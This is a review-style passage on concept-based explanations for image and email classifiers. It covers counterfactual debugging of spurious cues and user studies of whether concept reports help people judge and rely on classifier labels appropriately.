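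### What is in the image and what the network registered

PRIME's tags come from a model separate from the classifier, so they describe the image, not what the classifier detected in it. For the network that treats streaky shadows as stripes, PRIME could reveal the network's errors on plain-chested birds in dappled light, but an accurate tagger will not tag those birds as striped. Only concepts read from the network's own activations can show that it detected something that isn't there.

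The two kinds of list are most useful together. If the network's list for a photograph includes stripes but the tags don't, the network may be detecting stripes that aren't there. If the error rate for these photographs is much higher than for those of other plain-chested birds, the comparison has revealed a failure mode and a plausible reason for it.

The detector might still be responding to something other than stripes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that even accurate linear detectors often rely on features that merely accompany the concept. *CB-SLICE* (2026) partly avoids this problem by searching for groups of errors among the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model, because the model's predicted label depends on those scores even if they don't measure the named concepts.

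### Looking for the change that would correct a mistake

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a single mistake whose true label is known and ask which change of concepts would have prevented it. They use the same sort of concept vectors as the post-hoc bottleneck. Let *a* be the image's activations at one layer, *t* the rest of the network, *y* the true label and *vₖ* the vector for concept *k*, scaled so that one unit is the largest amount seen in the example images. The method looks for weights *wₖ* that minimise

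loss(*y*, *t*(*a* + Σₖ *wₖvₖ*)) + α|*w*|₁ + β|*w*|₂.

The loss pushes the prediction towards the true label, and the two penalties keep the change small and limited to a few concepts. Bounds on each weight prevent the method from adding a concept that its detector already finds in the activations, removing one that the detector doesn't find, or going beyond the range in the example images.

In one illustration, a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, and the correction adds stripes and removes polka dots. The bounds allow this removal only if the detector found polka dots in the activations, so it must have found some even though a zebra has none, and PRIME's tags could not have revealed this.

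To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers of five animals and planted one correlation in each classifier's training data. In one, every training photograph of a dog had snow in it. They then took 50 misclassified photographs of the animal without the correlated concept, such as dogs without snow, and checked whether the method ranked that concept among its top three.

| Method | Companion in the top three |
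|---|---|
| Full method | 95% |
| Changing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier method | 73% |
| Full method, classifier without the correlation | 4% |
| Random choice | 2% |

The fourth row matters most because it shows that the method doesn't attribute a failure to snow whenever a dog stands on grass. The joint search adds little here, since changing one concept at a time works nearly as well. The bounds are more useful when a class appears with two different concepts in training. If every training dog appeared with either water or a bed, changing one concept at a time attributes the failure to missing water even in a photograph that contains water.

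When the same concept recurs in the explanations of many mistakes, it is evidence of a failure mode. Abid and colleagues examined a classifier of 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 photographs of the lightest skin tones and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of the 24 misclassified test photographs of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. They also tested a chest X-ray classifier trained only on frontal views, and "lateral view" ranked first for all 150 misclassified side views they tried.

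These medical results are less conclusive than they look. All 150 X-rays were side views that the classifier got wrong, so there is no error rate for side views to compare with the rate for frontal ones. The search also proposes a correction for every mistake, even when no concept describes the cause. The animal tests used a classifier without the planted correlation as a control, but the medical tests had no such control. The skin classifier was right only 20% of the time overall, so an error on dark skin hardly needs a special explanation. The imbalance in the training data makes skin color a believable explanation, but one could have found the imbalance by counting the photographs.

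### Whether people can use the patterns

Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, tested whether people could connect a list of concepts with a classifier's errors. Their classifier was a logistic regression that used object tags to predict whether a picture showed, say, a kitchen. The tags were its only input, so there is no distinction here between image tags and the classifier's own concepts. A program compared two groups of pictures, such as those wrongly classified as kitchens and those correctly classified as not kitchens. It searched a hierarchy of about 1.9 million Wikipedia categories for terms that fit one group but not the other, and the seven best concrete terms became the explanation.

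One hundred crowd workers each saw such explanations next to two sets of pictures and chose the set that the explanation described. Widmer and colleagues measured success by *d′*, which is 0 for guessing. A worker with no preference for either answer and a *d′* of 2 would be right about 84% of the time. The program's explanations gave values from 1.7 to 2.1, and explanations compiled from the suggestions of three people gave 3.1 to 15.3. (The highest values mean little more than that workers made hardly any mistakes.)

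Some of these comparisons are easier than they seem, because a list of things found in kitchens may be enough to tell real kitchens from false ones. The comparison between false kitchens and correctly rejected pictures is more informative, because neither set shows a kitchen. The program's explanations scored 1.74 in that comparison and the human ones 3.05, so people could recognise the pattern but did better with a human description. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for inspecting groups of errors, accordingly lets users edit the descriptions that language models write. Widmer and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict which new pictures the classifier would get wrong, which is harder than matching a description to pictures.

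Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers to improve classifiers. The team built nine post-hoc bottlenecks, each trained on photographs that paired one class with a misleading companion. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, while the test photographs had no cats. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They weren't told what the companion was, or how accurate the model was before or after their changes.

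| Change to the model | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random deletion, same number of concepts | 60.4% |
| Deletion by participants | 71.9% |
| Greedy deletion, using test results | 74.0% |
| Retraining on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Participants deleted 3.65 concepts per model on average and took about 34 seconds. All 30 participants improved accuracy averaged over the nine models, and eight of them improved every model. This is good evidence that people can spot a concept that doesn't belong, and the comparison with random deletion shows that not just any deletion would have helped.

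The study is weaker evidence that participants can find failures. They didn't have to look at errors or compare rates, because common sense is enough to tell that a cat is not part of a keyboard. Every model also had something to delete, so the study can't show whether participants would have left a sound model alone. The reported accuracy covers only the affected class, so any harm a deletion did to other classes would not show up.

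### When nobody suspects the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested sound models as well as faulty ones in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on this cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the planted cue. A model counted as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

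The concept-based method was TCAV, which estimates how strongly a class depends on each concept the user supplies. When the user supplied the planted cue as a concept, TCAV revealed the dependence on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. When the user supplied only ordinary concepts, such as clinical signs, a statistical test found no difference between the TCAV scores of faulty and sound models. The test may have missed a small difference because the number of concepts was limited, but a user comparing two charts by eye would be unlikely to do better.

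Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of the participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
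|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (a saliency map) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, TCAV lowered the median from 4 to 3, so people had some doubts but didn't reject it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such methods can confirm a visible cue that somebody already suspects. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, stating in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may also detect unsuspected cues.

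The pruning study seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, since its participants found the cat without a warning. The results probably differ because of how a cue gets onto the list. The bottleneck drew its concepts from a general knowledge base and displayed the ten most heavily weighted, so "cat" could appear without anyone thinking of it. With TCAV, people see a score for the hospital tag only if they have already thought to test for it. Recognising that a listed cue is out of place is much easier than thinking of the cue in the first place. This would also explain the trouble with blur, which people rarely think of as a thing in the picture.

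### Newer attempts

If that is right, methods that draw up the concept list from the data should do better, and some recent results suggest they do. *S²COPE* (2026) examined skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. Its concept generator produced "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture" although nobody had told it about the patches. Correcting the classifier was harder. Inserting a patch made it mislabel 74.9% of the malignant lesions it had previously labelled correctly. After the researchers filtered out training images with patches and retrained the last part of the classifier, the figure was still 59.9%. They also used labels for the patches to decide which concepts to filter on, so the repair, unlike the discovery, relied on already knowing about the patches.

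*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) also tries to automate the step of deciding which features are suspicious. It traces which internal features influence a class and flags those that have a strong influence but rarely occur together with the class's main feature. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds in a network trained on ImageNet. Rarity is a questionable sign of a misleading cue, though, because a hummingbird's nest appears in few photographs of hummingbirds but is good evidence of one.

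Deleting the concept may not be enough. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, point out that it can still leak through the remaining concepts, and that a model that relied on it heavily may perform badly without it. They therefore use the deleted concept's scores to reweight the training images. They shuffle the labels to break any link between label and concept, then train a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and scores from real ones. Each image's weight is the classifier's odds that its pair came from the shuffled set.

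For example, suppose half the birds in a collection are waterbirds, and 90% of waterbirds but only 10% of landbirds appear against water. Waterbirds against water make up 45% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each gets a weight of 5. In the reweighted collection, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird and no longer helps tell them apart. Because a few images with large weights can make training unstable, the method also pastes other backgrounds into some of the common combinations.

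Enouen and Galhotra report that deleting concepts, chosen using both human and automated feedback, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by up to 26% over the original model, on collections with known misleading cues. As with most of these repairs, independent evidence is scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) set out to compare such methods partly because nobody outside the groups that proposed the recent explanation-based ones had tested them thoroughly.

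## What people can infer from concept reports

The participants in the pruning study only had to know what a keyboard is to spot a cat among the concepts of a keyboard classifier. It is harder to work out which features a classifier relies on or predict how it will classify the next photograph, and concept explanations have done worse in experiments that test these abilities.

### Which features the network uses

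For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. A "Peeky" has one pair of legs shifted inwards, and a "Stretchy" has it shifted outwards. When the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. When the legs were clear, Peekies tended to have squarer blocks than Stretchies. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the species.

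A network learned to tell the two apart with 96.7% accuracy. Sixt and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time to see what it relied on. Moving the legs flipped 42% of its predictions, changing the colour 7%, and changing the block shape 4%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction, so they counted it as irrelevant.

They recruited 240 people online, all with a degree, and showed each of them one of three explanations:

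- *Concepts*: five directions found in the network's activations, each illustrated by example images with a highlighted region and no name.
- *Counterfactuals*: animals that gradually change as the network's prediction moves from one species to the other.
- *Sorted images*: 50 pictures in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.

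Participants then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the system. The table shows how often they were right.

| Attribute | Relevant? | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
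| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the concepts misled people. Those who saw them called the background relevant 81% of the time and the legs only 46% of the time. The result may even make the concepts look better than they were, because Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. Of these, 21 came from the concept group and 9 from the group with sorted images.

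Many participants expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, and their comments suggest that this misled them. One had looked for highlighted legs but found at least the whole animal highlighted in every image. Colour, block shape and posture also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region cannot show which of them is meant. For this reason, Sixt and colleagues had predicted that participants would do worse with concepts than with sorted images. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34), so even someone who interpreted them perfectly would have learned little about the prediction.

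The study is therefore strong evidence against unnamed highlighted regions, but much weaker evidence against a list with entries such as "red body: detected". The comparison with sorted images matters for both. For the sparrows, this would be a page of photographs sorted by the classifier's confidence that each shows a Le Conte's sparrow. A concept report takes more work to produce than such a page, so people ought to learn more from it. The pruning study had no comparison group that saw such a page.

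With all three explanations, some participants expected a relevant feature to hold in every image, so they decided that colour couldn't matter because some Stretchies were blue. Most of those who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. A reader of sparrow reports could similarly decide that stripes don't matter after seeing a few correctly labelled birds whose stripes weren't detected.

### How many concepts a reader can check

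Ramaswamy and colleagues used named concepts in their experiment with 125 crowd workers. Workers in three groups saw photographs of places, such as shops or homes, and marked which concepts on a list of 8, 16 or 32 were present. The interface used these marks to compute a score for each of four kinds of scene, and the worker guessed which one the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each kind of scene instead of a list. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct marks would give the network's prediction the highest score.

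| Explanation | Participants | Present concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, but their predictions were about as accurate. One likely reason is that the extra concepts had small weights, so missing them did little harm. The 5-point advantage over example images could easily be due to chance, because accuracy varied so widely between participants that the difference between two groups of 25 has a standard error of about 8 points.

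The task behind the last column also required less understanding than the heading suggests. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the participant's marks to score each scene and counted the highest-scoring scene as the participant's prediction. This measures how well people recognise concepts when a program does the arithmetic, so it can't show whether they could reason from the list themselves.

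Readers who check a report for wrong entries can mistake correct entries for errors, because people often fail to recognize concepts that are present. Even with eight concepts, people missed 28% of those present. Suppose a report correctly lists three concepts as detected, and a reader overlooks each with a probability of 28%, independently of the others. The reader then has a 1 − 0.717³, or about 63%, chance of thinking at least one entry is wrong. The true figure may be lower, since readers may look again when they see a concept listed as "detected". But these false alarms are probably about as common when the label is right as when it is wrong, so they make real errors in the report a less useful sign that the label is wrong.

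Participants also chose the explanation they preferred, after seeing how many of the network's predictions each could account for. Sixteen concepts was the most popular choice (33%), followed by eight (28%) and 32 (21%), while only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. That limit is based mainly on these preferences, because nobody did the recognition task with 64 concepts. Participants also had no option between 32 and 64, and recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16.

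### Imprecise and wrong concepts

These participants marked the concepts themselves, so none of them saw a list with wrong entries. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied how people react when the concepts don't quite match the picture. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) Thirty-three people from a university's participant pool judged a simulated AI that labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. In each of 60 trials, they first said whether the label was correct. They then saw a concept, presented as what the AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Each concept was a set of five image snippets without words. Müller chose the snippets by hand to control how they differed from the picture.

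| Type of concept | Snippets for a picture of someone walking on the tracks | Mean rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on the tracks and elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

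All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between wrong actions and generalisations. Müller had expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise concepts, because an AI that groups everyone on the tracks may have learned what makes the scene dangerous, while an AI that detects standing instead of walking has made a mistake. But participants rated generalisations and wrong actions similarly, perhaps partly because they paid little attention to actions. When asked to name the wrong-action concepts, they mentioned the tracks in 96% of their answers and any action in only 35%.

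They did notice errors about where people were in relation to the tracks, and lowered their ratings accordingly. So readers can take a wrong concept seriously if they think the feature is important. But a feature that seems minor to a reader may have a large weight in the classifier. Someone who thinks a white throat is a trivial detail may ignore a wrong entry that decided the label.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether people mind when an AI relies on something irrelevant. Their 59 participants rated 128 decisions by a similar simulated AI. If all five concept images repeated the background of the classified picture, the AI was using the background. Participants had learned from an instruction video that too much similarity raises doubts about whether an AI will recognise other images. Even so, average ratings did not differ significantly between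 repeated backgrounds (55.0) and varied ones (53.6). Forty participants hardly distinguished between the two, 14 preferred the repeated background, and five preferred the varied one.

When the concept images showed people at the wrong distance from the tracks, participants gave higher ratings if the background was repeated, even though the AI had apparently replaced a relevant feature with an irrelevant one. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may judge whether a feature matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI relies on it, and ignore the feature if it doesn't matter.

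Both studies tested novices with hand-made explanations that contained no words. To find the problem with the background, participants had to notice a repetition across several images and recognise it as a fault. With a named entry such as "testing site: detected", they would not have to notice the repetition themselves. Müller also suggests that a label such as "being on tracks" could help people recognise a generalisation. Müller and Klausing point out that concept explanations have helped people find biases in some other studies, but that those studies typically used single, easily isolated features, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

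### Liking a list, understanding it and judging with it

These experiments measure different things. A person may like the sparrow report because it uses plain words, and may understand that undetected stripes count in favour of Le Conte's, but still not know whether the label is right. To judge the label, the person has to look at the chest, notice the stripes and have some idea of how often such errors accompany wrong labels.

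Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that these outcomes can conflict. Their simulated AI decided from pictures of meals whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. One kind of explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, which is very close to a concept report, and the other showed four photographs of similar meals. The ingredient lists were sometimes wrong. For example, one listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

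In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers from its explanations. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would use the AI to make. In the second, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with a different kind of explanation in each half of the experiment.

| Measure | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
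|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| Preferred by | 38% | 62% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| *Making one's own decision* | | |
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted more by | 65% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

In the second experiment, people preferred the ingredient list, although they corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The experiment found no difference between the explanations in how well people predicted the AI's answers. Neither preferences nor predictions would therefore have shown which explanation helped people correct more mistakes.

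Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when making their own decision they can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient list more demanding, so those in the second may have skipped it more often. In a smaller study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. One said of the list that "you can see what it's detecting but not why". *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) also reports a lack of attention. Its researchers had assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found that they did not.

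The 48% is discouraging because conditions were unusually favourable. Wrong ingredients seem to have appeared only with wrong recommendations, so anyone who noticed that the "bacon" was beetroot had an excellent reason to disagree. Still, the figure doesn't show that the list did harm. People without AI were right 46% of the time across all meals. Buçinca and colleagues compare the list only with the similar meals for wrong recommendations, so the list may have been better or worse than a recommendation with no explanation.

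Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in *HIVE* between understanding an explanation and using it to judge a prediction. One of the methods they tested, ProtoTree, classifies birds with a decision tree that compares parts of the photograph with stored image patches. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly. But when they used ProtoTree's explanations to judge whether its predictions were right, their accuracy was about 53%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Across all the methods, participants rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and a little lower after seeing their scores. They would still choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by 6.2% on average for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

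### What confirmation bias predicts

Kim and colleagues measured how often people believed a classifier's predictions when shown heat maps or explanations that use stored image patches. For the four methods tested on birds, participants believed 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. However, no group judged the predictions without explanations, so some of this belief may come from a general willingness to believe a computer.

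*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a narrower form, which it calls explanation confirmation bias. People judge an explanation by how well it matches what they expected to see. When the researchers evaluated explanations of a language model, they noticed that they considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen.

The sparrow report at the start, with five correct entries and one wrong one, could make two readers disagree more about the label. A reader who already believes the label might count the five correct entries as support and blame the missed stripes on a shadow, while one who doubts it might treat the missed stripes as proof that the label is wrong.

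Most people who need a concept report can't tell sparrow species apart, so their initial belief about a label has to come from their opinion of the classifier. If they trust it, we would expect confirmation bias to make them accept too many wrong labels. We would also expect them to find a report more convincing when it has more entries that are easy to get right. A correct "crested head: not detected" gives them another reason to agree with the label, even if such entries are just as common with wrong labels as with right ones.

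*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) mentions other biases that predict different results. Negativity bias leads people to give negative information more weight than equally strong positive information. A single wrong entry could then outweigh five correct ones, and the reader would reject too many correct labels. The primacy effect leads people to form an opinion from the first thing they learn, so the reader's judgment would depend heavily on whether the stripes came first or last. An experiment could distinguish between these predictions by varying the position of the wrong entry and the number of correct ones.

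Müller's ratings provide some indirect evidence. When participants agreed with the AI that a scene was dangerous, their average rating fell from 90.8 with precise concepts to 44.3 with irrelevant ones. When they disagreed with that label, it fell from 40.7 to 18.3. So participants still noticed bad concepts when they agreed with the AI, contrary to a simple version of confirmation bias, although the ratings they gave when they disagreed started lower and had less room to fall. Agreement still mattered a lot, since participants rated irrelevant concepts higher when they agreed with the label than precise concepts when they disagreed. That isn't necessarily a bias, because the instructions allowed them to consider whether the label was correct. Unlike a novice with two sparrows, they could also judge the danger for themselves.

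### Whether better lists would help

One objection is that these studies tested bad concept reports, with too many concepts or concepts that people couldn't interpret. This is a good objection to the study by Sixt and colleagues, in which the concepts had no names and were only weakly connected to the output. It may also apply to the two railway studies. Named lists have been better at revealing concepts that don't belong, as the pruning study showed.

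But the reply doesn't explain all the results. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, shorter lists made concepts easier to recognise without improving the predictions much. Buçinca and colleagues used short lists of familiar foods, and people still followed about half of the wrong recommendations. A shorter list or clearer names wouldn't solve that problem if people don't study the list.

Much of the newer work on improving concepts tests whether people can recognise them. *ConEx* (2026) asks participants to describe each concept in a word or two, then measures whether their descriptions are similar for the same concept and different for different concepts. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people name concepts and pick out the image that didn't belong in a set. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues surveyed 38 people about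 how interpretable the team's concepts were, with and without the relevant pixels highlighted. These tests can rule out concepts that nobody understands, but Sixt and colleagues object that such tasks are too simple to measure what people learn about the model.

Enouen and Galhotra came closer to a practical task by asking people to mark concepts that seemed irrelevant to the prediction. But they explained in the instructions how a classifier can wrongly use snow as evidence of a wolf, and told participants that they had added some potentially misleading concepts to the list. People will probably read a list more carefully when they know there is something to find.

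A fairer test of the reply would use the same classifier and photographs for everyone, and vary only the length of the list and whether the concepts have names. Participants would predict which new photographs the classifier gets wrong, and a comparison group would see only photographs sorted by the classifier's predictions. The test needn't be expensive, since Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one kind of explanation with their sorted images would cost about £1,400, excluding software licences.

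## Whether concept reports help people decide when to rely on a classifier

A classifier's user can err by accepting a wrong label or rejecting a correct one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of *appropriate reliance*, in which people agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. The paper notes that the literature has no settled definition, but this one is precise enough for judging the experiments on concept reports.

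### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 photographs, each with two possible labels, and a reader accepts 80% of its labels at random. The reader accepts 64 right labels and rejects 4 wrong ones, making 68 correct decisions. If a persuasive but useless explanation leads the reader to accept 90% of the labels, still at random, the reader makes 72 + 2 = 74 correct decisions. The reader's accuracy has risen by six points, although the reader is no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

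More generally, let *p* be the share of labels that are right, *a* the share of right labels that the reader follows, and *b* the share of wrong labels that the reader follows. Then

accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

If an explanation raises both *a* and *b* by *d*, accuracy changes by (2*p* − 1)*d*, so it rises whenever the classifier is right more than half the time. The difference *a* − *b* better measures whether the reader can tell right labels from wrong ones. In the example, this difference is zero with and without the explanation.

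A reader who accepted every label would get 80 right, which beats both of these results. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a group of studies in which explanations raised people's accuracy, but never above that of the AI alone. These results don't show whether the explanations improved anyone's judgement or only persuaded people to follow the AI more often. A smaller group of studies found that people with AI outperformed both the AI alone and unaided people.

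Splitting the results by whether the AI is right can reveal effects that cancel out in the average. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on judging the sentiment of texts and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made no observable difference overall, but people did better with them when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice, so the paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two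 apart.

Neither experiment used concept lists. Concept lists might do better, because a reader can check each entry against the photograph.

### Two experiments with 705 people

Bogani and colleagues tested this with the sparrow classifier and with a second classifier, built in the same way, that labels emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Although the second classifier doesn't use images, the comparison is useful because the two tasks are difficult in different ways. Most people have some experience judging suspicious emails, but the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are partly a matter of opinion. Two of the researchers annotated the emails independently and agreed on only 74% of the entries. Most participants had presumably never tried to tell the birds apart, but the two researchers agreed on 90% of the bird entries.

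The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- *No AI*: the participant saw only the email or photograph.
- *Label only*: the participant also saw the classifier's label.
- *Fixed concepts*: the participant saw the label and the six concepts, marked as detected or not detected.
- *Editable concepts*: the participant could also click on a concept to change it and see whether the label changed.

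Everyone judged ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The classifier had labelled eight of the ten correctly, so it was 80% accurate for every participant. The email classifier was 92.3% accurate on its full set of test emails. The five most accurate people in each group received a £5 bonus, and the instructions included a warning that blind trust could lead to errors. After exclusions, 363 people remained in the email task and 342 in the sparrow task.

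| Group | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three groups with AI did significantly better than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from one another. For the sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without AI, while the label-only group did not. But the differences between the groups with concepts (82% and 83%) and the label-only group (79%) were far from significant, so the sparrow results don't show that concepts add anything to the label.

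The best groups also scored only three points above the 80% that anyone could have reached by accepting every label. Bogani and colleagues compared the groups with one another but did not compare them with this 80% baseline.

### Emails: fewer wrong labels accepted

The averages don't show that the email groups differed when the classifier was wrong. People with fixed concepts judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047 after correcting for twelve comparisons). When the classifier was right, both groups were correct about 87% of the time, as inferred from the published figures. People with concepts therefore rejected more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones, as appropriate reliance requires. The difference *a* − *b* was about 55 points for them and about 42 for people who saw only the label.

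People without AI did about as well on the misclassified emails as people with fixed concepts, so the concepts don't seem to have given anyone a new ability to spot fraud. More likely, seeing a wrong label without concepts led some people to abandon the answer they would otherwise have given, and the concepts gave them a reason to keep that answer.

The result is also less secure than it looks from its p-value. The experiment had only six misclassified emails, and each participant saw two, so each percentage is based on fewer than 200 judgements. People with editable concepts saw the same information as those with fixed concepts but had no significant advantage over the label-only group on these emails. The two concept groups didn't differ significantly from each other, so the discrepancy may be due to chance, but a robust effect should have appeared in both.

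Bogani and colleagues also removed the senders' addresses, because a suspicious address is strong evidence of fraud and the concepts don't cover it. Removing the addresses makes the effect of the concepts easier to see, but in an ordinary inbox people might look at the address and ignore the list of concepts.

### Sparrows: more labels accepted

The pattern was different for the sparrows. The table splits the results by whether the classifier was right. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other published figures, and rounding could make them wrong by four or five points.

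| Group | Correct when the label was right | Correct when the label was wrong | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74% | about 69% | about 43 |
| Label only | 85% | about 55% | about 40 |
| Fixed concepts | 90% | about 50% | about 40 |
| Editable concepts | 89% | 60% | about 49 |

(People without AI never saw the label, so for them *a* and *b* show how often their own answer happened to match it.)

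Fixed concepts seem to have made people accept more right labels, and slightly more wrong ones, than they did when shown the label alone. A useless but persuasive explanation would have the same effect. However, the five-point gain on right labels wasn't significant, so the concepts may have had no effect. When the label was wrong, no difference between groups was significant. The closest to significance was between fixed concepts and no AI (p = .058), where people did better without AI.

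Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with them. The sparrow task fits the first two conditions better than the email task. But among all participants, the only significant advantage of concepts over the label alone was on misclassified emails, where the task was familiar and the concepts were vague. The email detector was also more accurate than the sparrow detector, judged by the datasets' own annotations (an F1 score of 0.83 compared with 0.64), so people may have done better with the email reports because those reports contained fewer errors.

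The sparrow study also excluded many more participants, 209 of 551, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without AI. Bogani and colleagues suggest that people in this group weren't used to finding text on the screen and overlooked the instructions hidden there. If the exclusions removed mainly careless people, the remaining members of that group were unusually careful, and the comparison understates the benefit of AI. To fill the depleted groups, the researchers assigned the last 151 participants to specific conditions instead of at random, but the results were the same for the first 400 alone.

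### Who edits the concepts, and what they change

People with editable concepts changed wrong entries more often than right ones:

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right entries changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed anything | 31 of 87 | 30 of 86 |

So people could recognise some of the errors, especially for the sparrows, but they left most of them unchanged. The instructions had asked them to adjust the concepts to match their own assessment even when they agreed with the label, so an unchanged error suggests that the reader either missed it or didn't bother to correct it. About a third of the participants never changed anything. The others changed roughly half of the wrong entries for the sparrows and a third for the emails.

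Some of the changes to correct entries were probably experiments rather than disagreements, since the instructions also encouraged people to explore how their changes affected the label.

For the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The sparrow result persisted when Bogani and colleagues left out people who never edited, and their analysis accounted for differences between participants and between photographs, so it is unlikely that the result arose only because some people were more motivated in general. But people chose when to edit, and they may have done so when they could see the features clearly and would have answered correctly anyway.

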